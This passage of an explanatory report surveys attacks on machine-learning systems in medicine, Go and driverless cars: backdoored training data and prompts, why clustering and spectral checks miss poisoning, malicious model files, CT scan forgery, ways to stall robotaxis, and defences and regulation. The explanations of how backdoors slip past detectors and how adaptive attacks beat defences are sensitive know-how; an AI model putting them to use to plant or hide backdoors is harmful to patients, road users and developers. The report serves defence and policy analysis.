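Tamang's X-rays were far smaller than the images a radiologist reads, but backdoors also work on larger medical models. *FIBA* (2021) planted backdoors in systems for skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in learned prompts, short lists of numbers that adapt a large medical model to a new task without changing its weights. Because these prompts are small and easy to share, an attacker could post a backdoored one on a public site.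 Earlier work had reached success rates above 90% with backdoored prompts, and Khan and colleagues found that some backdoors still worked when they moved the prompt to a different model.

### Who supplies the data, and who checks it?

Volunteers' computers play many of KataGo's training games, so a dishonest volunteer could try to submit false ones. KataGo's website also offers extra networks trained by outside contributors, some of whom go by usernames. Nothing suggests that any of these networks is malicious, but a test of playing strength would not reveal a backdoor.

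Driving companies often pay outside firms to label their recordings, and Han and colleagues considered an attack by a dishonest labelling firm. Having staff check for mislabelled images may not be enough, because in a second version of the attack each altered photograph looked correct at full size and turned into a different scene, with cones, only when the training software shrank it. Medical developers use public scan collections and images from dozens of hospitals, which no single institution can check in full.

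Tamang tested two automatic checks, both of which need the trained network and all its training data. They compare the network's internal values for images that share a label. Clustering splits these images into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of them. Spectral analysis ranks the images by how far their values lie from the average in the direction where the values vary most.

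Clustering detected at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays at every level of poisoning, but it detected none of the poisoned photographs when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Spectral analysis did little better than guessing (AUC 0.545), although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time.

The 35% limit can explain the failure of clustering. Suppose that an attacker moves a share *p* of the whole training set into a class that originally made up a share *q*. The poisoned share of that class is then

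$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

The ten CIFAR-10 classes are equal in size, so *q* is 0.1. Poisoning 5% of the set makes a third of the class fake, just under the limit, and poisoning 10% makes half of it fake. The real and fake halves then lie about equally far from the average, which would explain why the ranking failed too. A higher limit would catch this attack but would probably flag more clean images. The check already flagged about 3% of images in two of five runs on unpoisoned data.

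Attempts to remove a backdoor can also fail. Han and colleagues tried a common method, deleting rarely active units from a lane detector's network. Deleting a few left the backdoor in place, and deleting more ruined the detector. Khan and colleagues had more success against backdoors in prompts. They trained a replacement prompt on a small set of trusted images while making it differ from the suspect prompt. This weakened the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did.

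### Copying a model

An attacker who steals the weights of a car's model can use white-box attacks instead of black-box ones. They can calculate gradients and test attacks on their own computers, with no limit on attempts and no risk of being noticed.

Imitating a model can be easier than stealing its files. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its answers and trains a new network on them. With white-box access to this imitation, the attacker can design attacks on it and rely on them transferring to the original. The attacks may be weaker against the original, as they were against Mądry and colleagues' resistant network.

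Attackers can sometimes use a free model in place of the one they are targeting. Bin Jahlan and colleagues built their attack on LanguageBind, a public video model, and it changed another model's descriptions of driving videos 71% of the time. That model was Video-LLaVA. Theft of a model may also expose other information. Smith and Ingram describe work that reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model.

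KataGo and the public pathology models are freely available, so attackers don't need to steal them. A carmaker keeps its weights private, but every car it sells contains a copy of the software, and the buyer can take the car apart. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that, with physical access to the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance, they could take control of it and read out code and data.

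### Why opening a model file can run code

Although a model file could be a plain list of numbers, many developers save models with pickle, a format for the programming language Python that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These instructions can include commands that have nothing to do with the model. The computer runs them as it opens the file, before anyone uses the model.

Smith and Ingram report that security researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. More turned up in early 2025, despite new safeguards. Keras, a popular library for neural networks, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but the library can still run such code from files in its older format.

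The software around a model can also be malicious. In late 2022, someone uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, another widely used library. Some developers who installed a test version of PyTorch received the malicious package instead, which collected usernames and private files.

Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures, which let users check that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data was clean. A format that stored only numbers would stop hidden code from running, but it would preserve a backdoor in the weights.

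Smith and Ingram cite attacks that make a model misbehave only after someone compresses it by rounding its weights to fit a small device. A developer who tests the full-size model would see nothing wrong. Portable equipment such as the malaria detector depends on this rounding.

### Breaking into cars

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a motorway. They got in through the car's internet-connected entertainment system and disabled the accelerator from miles away. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025, researchers from the security company PCAutomotive showed that they could control the steering of a 2020 Nissan Leaf through its entertainment system, even while the car was moving.

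Neither attack involved a neural network, and better training would not have stopped either one. An intruder inside a driverless car could alter the camera images before they reach the network, which some attacks on driving models assume is possible, or bypass the network and send false commands to the steering.

### Adding and removing tumours in CT scans

Hospitals store scans on archive servers that exchange files with scanners and radiologists' computers. With a quick search, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. Their paper, *CT-GAN*, examines whether an intruder could change a diagnosis by altering a scan before the radiologist sees it. They tested access in a real hospital and the alterations separately on scans from a public collection.

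With a hospital's permission, a team broke in at night by waiting until cleaners opened the doors. They took 30 seconds to connect a small device between the CT scanner and the network, and could control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the scan, which the network carried without encryption. Within ten minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

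The altered scans came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Mirsky and colleagues trained one GAN to fill a gap in a lung scan with a large nodule, a lump that may be cancer, and another to fill it with healthy-looking tissue. Each GAN used the surrounding anatomy, so its output joined up with nearby tissue. Each took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, and the finished software could alter a scan automatically in milliseconds.

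Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were altered. A program that had won a million-dollar lung-cancer detection contest in 2017 also diagnosed the scans. The table shows how often they were deceived.

| Altered scans | Radiologists' readings | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

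On the 20 genuine scans, the radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of sick patients and raised no false alarms about healthy ones, so lack of skill does not explain their errors on the altered scans. According to the paper's summary, the program was wrong about every patient whose scan was altered, but the detailed results show it still found cancer in four patients whose tumours the attack software was supposed to have removed. The radiologists judged that a third of the fake tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up.

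Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. They still accepted 60% of the fake tumours according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. They also missed 87% or 90% of the removals. The warning helped somewhat with added tumours but also made the radiologists suspect genuine ones.

The team also tried a cruder forgery, pasting tumours from other patients into ten scans. One radiologist identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

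The test was small, and three-quarters of the scans in the first round were altered, far more than any radiologist would see in practice. But the altered scans deceived the radiologists so often that a larger study would probably not reverse the result. The scanner could prevent the deception by digitally signing each scan, since any later change would invalidate the signature. The standard file format already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them.

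### How do cost and reach compare with crafted inputs?

Computing is seldom the main obstacle. The CT scan forgery needed about two days on one graphics card and Tamang's backdoor needed 47 relabelled images, though finding the cyclic attack on KataGo took years of computing. The routes differ more in the access they require and how many systems they affect.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it can affect | What stops it |
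|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or pulsed light | To be near the road, usually after practising on a similar model | Vehicles that pass | Removing the object or light |
| Poisoned data | A way to add tens or hundreds of examples before training | Every copy of the model that sees the trigger | Retraining on clean data |
| Malicious model file | Someone who downloads and opens it | Each computer that opens it | Deleting the file and cleaning the computer |
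| Break-in | A software flaw, a password or physical access | One hospital, or every car with the same flaw | A software update or new passwords |

Poisoning has the widest reach for the least computing, but the attacker has to act long before the system is in use and may never learn whether the developer kept the poisoned examples. The attacker also has to put the trigger in front of the system. If the trigger is traffic cones, for example, that means placing them on the road as well as poisoning the training data, while an attack with a printed sign only requires access to the road.

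A successful break-in gives an attacker the most control. An intruder who can alter a scan doesn't need to know which program will analyze it, and the change can deceive the radiologist too.

Only some of these routes are known to have been used outside research. The malicious files on Hugging Face and the fake PyTorch package were real, but they targeted the computers of people who downloaded them. None of the backdoor studies describes a poisoned game program, car or medical classifier in actual use, although a backdoor leaves normal accuracy unchanged until triggered and could easily go unnoticed.

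## Which failures on public roads could an attacker reproduce?

Driverless taxis have blocked an ambulance, entered closed freeway lanes and pulled away against a police officer's signal without anyone trying to make them fail. Someone with no knowledge of the software could use reports of these incidents to recreate some of the situations in which the cars failed.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

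In July 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. The cars stayed stopped until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the spread of robotaxis and posted videos showing others how to stop one.

A car is right to stop when there is an unknown object on its bonnet, because the object may be blocking a sensor. By putting a cone there, the protesters could choose when a car stopped, but they couldn't steer it or make it speed up.

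Traffic cones trapped six Waymos near a Highway 101 on-ramp one night in April 2024. The first, heading for its depot, pulled over inside the coned-off area, and other cars followed it in, some with human drivers. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard, in *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), that the first car couldn't reroute because the only other route was the freeway, which the company's Bay Area cars then used only with a human driver. Waymo staff cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

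### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

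In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

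Waymo noticed no unusual problems until about 5 p.m., although traffic lights had been failing since noon. A queue for remote help could explain the delay, because waits stay short until requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

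City agencies described the harm in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Firefighters sent to the substation that had caused the power cut had to move another Waymo out of the way. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

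Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of them the next day. By the end of January, it had an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests.

Those changes dealt with power cuts, but heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymos in and around San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Other Waymos queued behind one disabled car instead of driving round it, as SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reported. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society had also noticed robotaxis blocking one another during the power cut, and suggested that such jams may be hard to clear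 if the company's system treats each car as independent.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and filed a recall with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. In CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said his car sped up among the signs and lights while police chased it.

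Waymo finished updating the cars on 29 June, and public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Despite the fix, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its operating limits, according to the description of the company's next recall filing in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

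On 6 November, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited the patrol incident and a 5 November incident in which three Waymos entered a closure on Highway 101. It called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

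### What the recalls fixed

Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a remote software update. The table lists the four recalls of 2026 and one from December 2025 that is under review again.

| Recall | Cars | Cause given | Harm reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | An update made cars calculate that they were blocking the bus, so they drove on | 12 citations, no collisions | Update finished eight weeks after the first known case |
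| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars could slow for floodwater without stopping | One empty car drove on into floodwater | Limits on when and where cars drive, set the same day; final fix in development |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars missed the zone or put other hazards first | 13 entries into construction zones | Update finished six weeks after the last entry |
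| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could drop an order to stop once the officer was hidden | One collision | Update finished six months after the crash |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving | 11 entries, no collisions | Freeway driving suspended; no final fix by late November |

The school-bus fault shows how an update can introduce an error. The software already had a feature that moved cars out of the way of buses, but it became a problem only when an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after it was installed, according to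 Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

The flood recall may also be unfinished. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists only interim limits, and Waymo doesn't appear to have announced a final fix since. The limits weren't enough at first, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

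The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo had stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo began installing the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, a date that The Straits Times confirms in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

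### One fault in thousands of cars

Each of the five recall filings covered the whole fleet of a given generation or capability, because those cars shared the fault. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units fail together.

Suppose that a confusing lane closure misleads one human driver in 100, and that 100 drivers pass it, each making an independent decision. Now suppose that 100 driverless cars pass instead, all running the same software, and that there is a 1% chance that the software has a fault which this closure triggers every time. If *p* is 0.01 and *N* is the number of vehicles, then

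$$\text{independent drivers: } P(\text{all fail})=p^N \qquad \text{shared fault: } P(\text{all fail})=p$$

On average, one vehicle in 100 goes wrong, whether the vehicles are driven by humans or driverless. But the chance that ten or more of 100 human drivers go wrong is about 1 in 13 million, while the chance that all 100 driverless cars go wrong is 1 in 100.

The more useful difference for an attacker is that one driverless car's mistake predicts the next car's. Seeing one car make the mistake raises the next car's chance of making it to 100%, whereas seeing one human driver make it leaves the next driver's chance at 1%. The attacker can therefore test a trap on one car and expect it to work on the others.

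In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup a few minutes apart while a truck was towing it backwards at an angle. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that both cars had made the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move. The seven Waymo cars that entered construction lanes on 18 May are probably another case of several cars making the same mistake.

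The calculation exaggerates the contrast. Cars with the same software encounter a closure from different positions and in different traffic, so a shared fault won't mislead every car. The recall filing doesn't report how many Waymos passed the same closures safely, so the real rate can't be estimated. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because drivers follow one another, as they did into the coned-off road in 2024.

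Sharing software also speeds up repairs. Waymo installed the school-bus correction in 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But a growing number of cars share any remaining fault. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) cleared Waymo to carry passengers in more of the state, despite a protest in which San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut.

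### Which of these could someone cause on purpose?

Stopping a car is the easiest failure to reproduce. Protesters have already done it with cones, which cost very little, and the method needs no testing. It stops one car at a time, but other robotaxis may queue behind the first on a narrow street. Someone could get a similar effect by booking many cars to the same dead-end street. The danger comes mostly from what the stopped cars block, as in the case of the delayed ambulance.

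An attacker could give a car false directions almost as easily. Anyone can put on a reflective jacket and raise a hand, and a car that obeys officers has to determine whether that person is an officer. The recent update could make the trick last longer, because a car should now keep obeying an order to stop after it loses sight of the person who gave it. Cars that remember road signs could likewise keep obeying a false sign after losing sight of it. Human drivers also obey people in reflective jackets, though they may become suspicious sooner.

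Sending cars into closed freeway lanes would be much harder. The cones and signs were genuine, and the cars drove past them. Waymo attributes the latest cases to unusual circumstances, so an attacker would have to find those circumstances by experimenting on a busy freeway. Removing the cones would mislead human drivers too. Waymo also has no driverless taxis on freeways while the suspension lasts.

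Floods and school buses would be of little use to an attacker, and restaging the towed pickup incident would wreck the attacker's own vehicle. Overloading the remote staff could affect the most cars, but the 2025 overload began with a substation fire, and someone able to cut power to a third of a city could do far more harm than delaying taxis. An easier method would have to trigger help requests from hundreds of cars at once, and Waymo now has an alert for one kind of surge.

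### Has anyone attacked a driverless car's perception?

No malicious attack on a driverless car's perception appears to be documented outside research, where laboratory attacks have used altered signs, lasers and pulsed light. The incidents above involved ordinary closures, weather, traffic and software errors. The cone protests were deliberate, but they relied on the cars detecting a real object.

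People also attack the cars in ways that require no knowledge of neural networks. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) describes vandals attacking a Waymo and leaving the passenger inside helpless.

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for burglary, where the victim notices the loss. A recall report describes what the car did and which part of the software was at fault, so it could record a deliberately misleading object as an ordinary misreading. The company holds the camera and lidar recordings that might show the difference. Some attacks would be hard to miss, though, because a printed sign has to stay in view and bystanders often film robotaxis. Footage of the patrol-car incident spread online before the DMV announced its ban.

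## What can defenders do, and what do regulators require?

Developers can train a neural network to resist inputs crafted to fool it, or add checks around it that limit the harm when it is fooled. Each method protects against only some attacks, and either reduces accuracy or requires more computing time or staff. Carmakers selling in Europe and American makers of internet-connected medical devices must already manage conventional cybersecurity risks. The rules that mention adversarial examples or data poisoning either haven't taken effect or aren't binding.

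### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average error on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst errors that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The "max" represents an attacker looking for the change to each image that causes the largest error, and the "min" represents the developer choosing weights *w* that keep that error low. Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack such as PGD. The program attacks each batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. With seven steps of PGD, each update takes about eight times as much computing as in ordinary training.

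*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images. It still labels 75.28% correctly when AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, can change each colour value by up to 8 steps in 255. Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2017, when the resistant network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 45.8% under a weaker attack.

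The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, or one error in 200 images, compared with about one in 16 for the robust one. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Ordinary networks of a similar type score about 95% to 96%, so the resistance itself may lower accuracy by only about two percentage points in this case. Across the CIFAR-10 models trained for this budget, accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower than for similar ordinary designs. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, the average drop was 8.5 points, and the robust models averaged only 46.7% accuracy under attack even though the budget was half as large.

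Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that attackers alter a share *q* of the images, and that the ordinary classifier gets all of those wrong. The robust CIFAR-10 model then gets more images right overall only if

$$75.3\,q+93.6\,(1-q)>99.5\,(1-q),\quad\text{that is, } q>7.3\%$$

Few hospitals or carmakers would expect attackers to alter one image in 14. A developer could still choose the robust model if the attacked cases matter much more, for example if each one could cause a crash. Developers can also choose a compromise by adjusting a trade-off parameter during training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two network designs with different settings of such a parameter. In both, raising the parameter improved accuracy under attack and reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

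Adversarial training does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. It also helps mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network that resists faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a sticker on it. In Go, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against but still lost to new ones.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof, but only for small changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its exact guarantee in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most common answer for a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of noisy copies and the runner-up for a share *p<sub>B</sub>*, no change to the image smaller than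 *R* can alter the result:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.99 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01,

$$R=0.125\times(2.33+2.33)\approx0.58$$

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers the winning label's share of the copies from 99% to Φ(2.33 − *d*/σ). With σ = 0.25, the share falls to 91% when *d* is 0.25 and to 50% when *d* is 0.58, where the runner-up could tie.

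The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, each can change by only

$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0015$$

This is about 0.4 of one of the 255 brightness steps, too little for an ordinary image file to record. On an image of this size, the guarantee would cover the 0.3-step changes that defeated Ma and colleagues' X-ray network, but not changes of one step. If an attacker altered only 1% of the pixels, the guarantee would cover changes of about 4 steps to each value, which is still far less than a sticker would cause.

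The guarantee requires a lot of computing. A car that classified 1,000 noisy copies of every frame at 30 frames a second would need 30,000 classifications a second for each camera. The software estimates *p<sub>A</sub>* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. More noise increases the radius but hides detail the network needs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022.

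### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

A defence can seem strong because its developers tested it with an attack that it happens to disrupt. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation. They reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They divided the network's scores by a large constant during training and removed the division afterwards. With a constant of 100, this made the finished network's scores about 100 times as large as usual.

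With two possible answers, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a small change in the score noticeably changes the probability. A score of 200 corresponds to a probability so close to 100% that a computer rounds the difference to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to take.

The same year, Carlini and David Wagner calculated the gradient from the scores, before the conversion to probabilities. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with and without the defence. The defence had hidden the gradient by enlarging the scores, but multiplying a score by 100 doesn't change its sign, so the border between the two answers stayed as close to each image as before and the errors remained.

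If the defence is a detector that gives each image an alarm score *D*, an adaptive attacker can try to fool the classifier and the detector together:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

The constant λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding the alarm. Testing a defence only against attacks that weren't designed for it gives little idea of how it would do against this attack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of methods, so even the 75.28% on CIFAR-10 might drop against an attack designed for that model. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem within its radius because the proof covers every attack there.

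### Checks around the network

Developers can also assume the network will sometimes be wrong and add checks that limit the consequences. The table shows which attacks from earlier sections each check would probably stop.

| Check | Would probably stop | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sensors | False lidar echoes, pulsed light, film over one sensor | An object that fools camera and lidar together, or false text on a sign |
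| Comparing with a map | An altered speed limit, a stop sign where there is no junction | False roadworks signs, hidden pedestrians |
| Consistency tests | A sign that flashes on a billboard for an eighth of a second | A printed false sign that stays in view |
| Detecting altered images | Faint pixel changes made without the detector in mind | Adaptive attacks |
| A human reader or remote operator | An answer that the image plainly contradicts | A realistic forged tumour |
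| Signed files | Scans, training images or model files altered after signing | False labels added before signing, or anything in front of the sensor |

How well several sensors protect a car depends on how it settles disagreements between them. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of fooling any one sensor, independently of the others. A car with two sensors that brakes if either detects an obstacle will miss a pedestrian hidden by the attack 4% of the time (0.2²), but a false obstacle will stop it 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the two figures swap. With three sensors and a majority vote, each error happens about 10% of the time. In real attacks, sensors aren't always fooled independently, as the combined attacks on cameras and lidar showed.

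A car can't always rely on its map instead of its camera, but it could use whichever gives the lower speed limit. McAfee's strip of tape would then not have made a Tesla speed up. A false 5 km/h sign would still slow the car, but that is usually less dangerous than speeding up.

Consistency tests, like the one with reflected chess boards, check properties that should hold whatever the right answer is. For instance, a real road sign grows smoothly in the image as the car approaches. These tests can't find errors that are consistent. KataGo, for example, would presumably misjudge a ring in the same way if someone rotated the board.

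When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose someone alters one scan in 100,000, and a detector catches 99.8% of altered scans and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine ones, the rates for Wang and colleagues' detector for pathology tiles. The hospital would have about 500 false alarms for each real one. It could rescan the flagged patients' slides at modest cost, but repeating 500 CT scans would expose patients to radiation for little benefit.

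A radiologist can check the software more independently by reading the scan before seeing its answer, though this loses some of the time the software was meant to save. A remote operator sees the road through the car's own cameras, so pulsed light that spoils the car's images also spoils the operator's view. Cars also have to queue for remote help when many need it at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

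Digitally signing scans would defeat an intruder like the one in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing would not stop a dishonest clinic that controls the scanner, or an attacker who steals the key.

### Rules for vehicles

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States hasn't joined the agreement behind it, so the regulation doesn't cover Waymo's taxis there.

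Under the regulation, a carmaker must have a certified cybersecurity management system and must assess the risks to each vehicle type. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle before approving the type. The carmaker must then monitor vehicles on the road and report to the authority at least once a year.

An annex lists the threats that carmakers must consider, such as hacked servers, forged wireless messages, tampered updates and infected USB sticks. It covers conventional security and doesn't mention machine learning, adversarial examples or training data. The closest entries concern sensor interference and false sensor readings, for example from a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. For sensor interference, the annex prescribes securing systems that have remote access, which wouldn't stop an attack with a laser or flashlight. It does suggest comparing data from different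 sources to catch falsified driving data.

Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about altered road signs. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a road sign doesn't fit that definition well.

Carmakers often meet these requirements by following ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard for finding and reducing cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life. The standard closely matches the requirements, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The standard sets out a process for conventional security and does not test whether a neural network resists crafted inputs.

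ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the risk that an AI component makes a mistake when nothing is broken. It complements the cybersecurity standard. Altered road signs don't fit neatly under either document, because the attacker deliberately causes the car's mistake without breaking into any system.

### The EU's AI Act

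*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, likewise distinguishes natural changes in the data from deliberate attacks.

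Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage others to develop. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require them to state its accuracy under attack. The developer of the best CIFAR-10 model could therefore publish its 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and omit its 75.28% accuracy under attack.

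In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The later date applies to medical image classifiers that need an outside assessment. A classifier already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. These rules may change again, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for such products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

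The AI Act mostly doesn't regulate cars directly, but the EU plans to add equivalent requirements to its vehicle laws "in due course". Go programs aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them.

### Medical devices in the United States

Since March 2023, American law has required companies seeking approval for a medical device that can connect to the internet to show how they will keep it secure. They have to submit plans for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives detailed, non-binding advice in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). It sets conventional security objectives, such as authenticity, confidentiality and timely updates, which also apply to devices that contain AI. Following them would make it harder for an intruder to alter a scan or replace a model.

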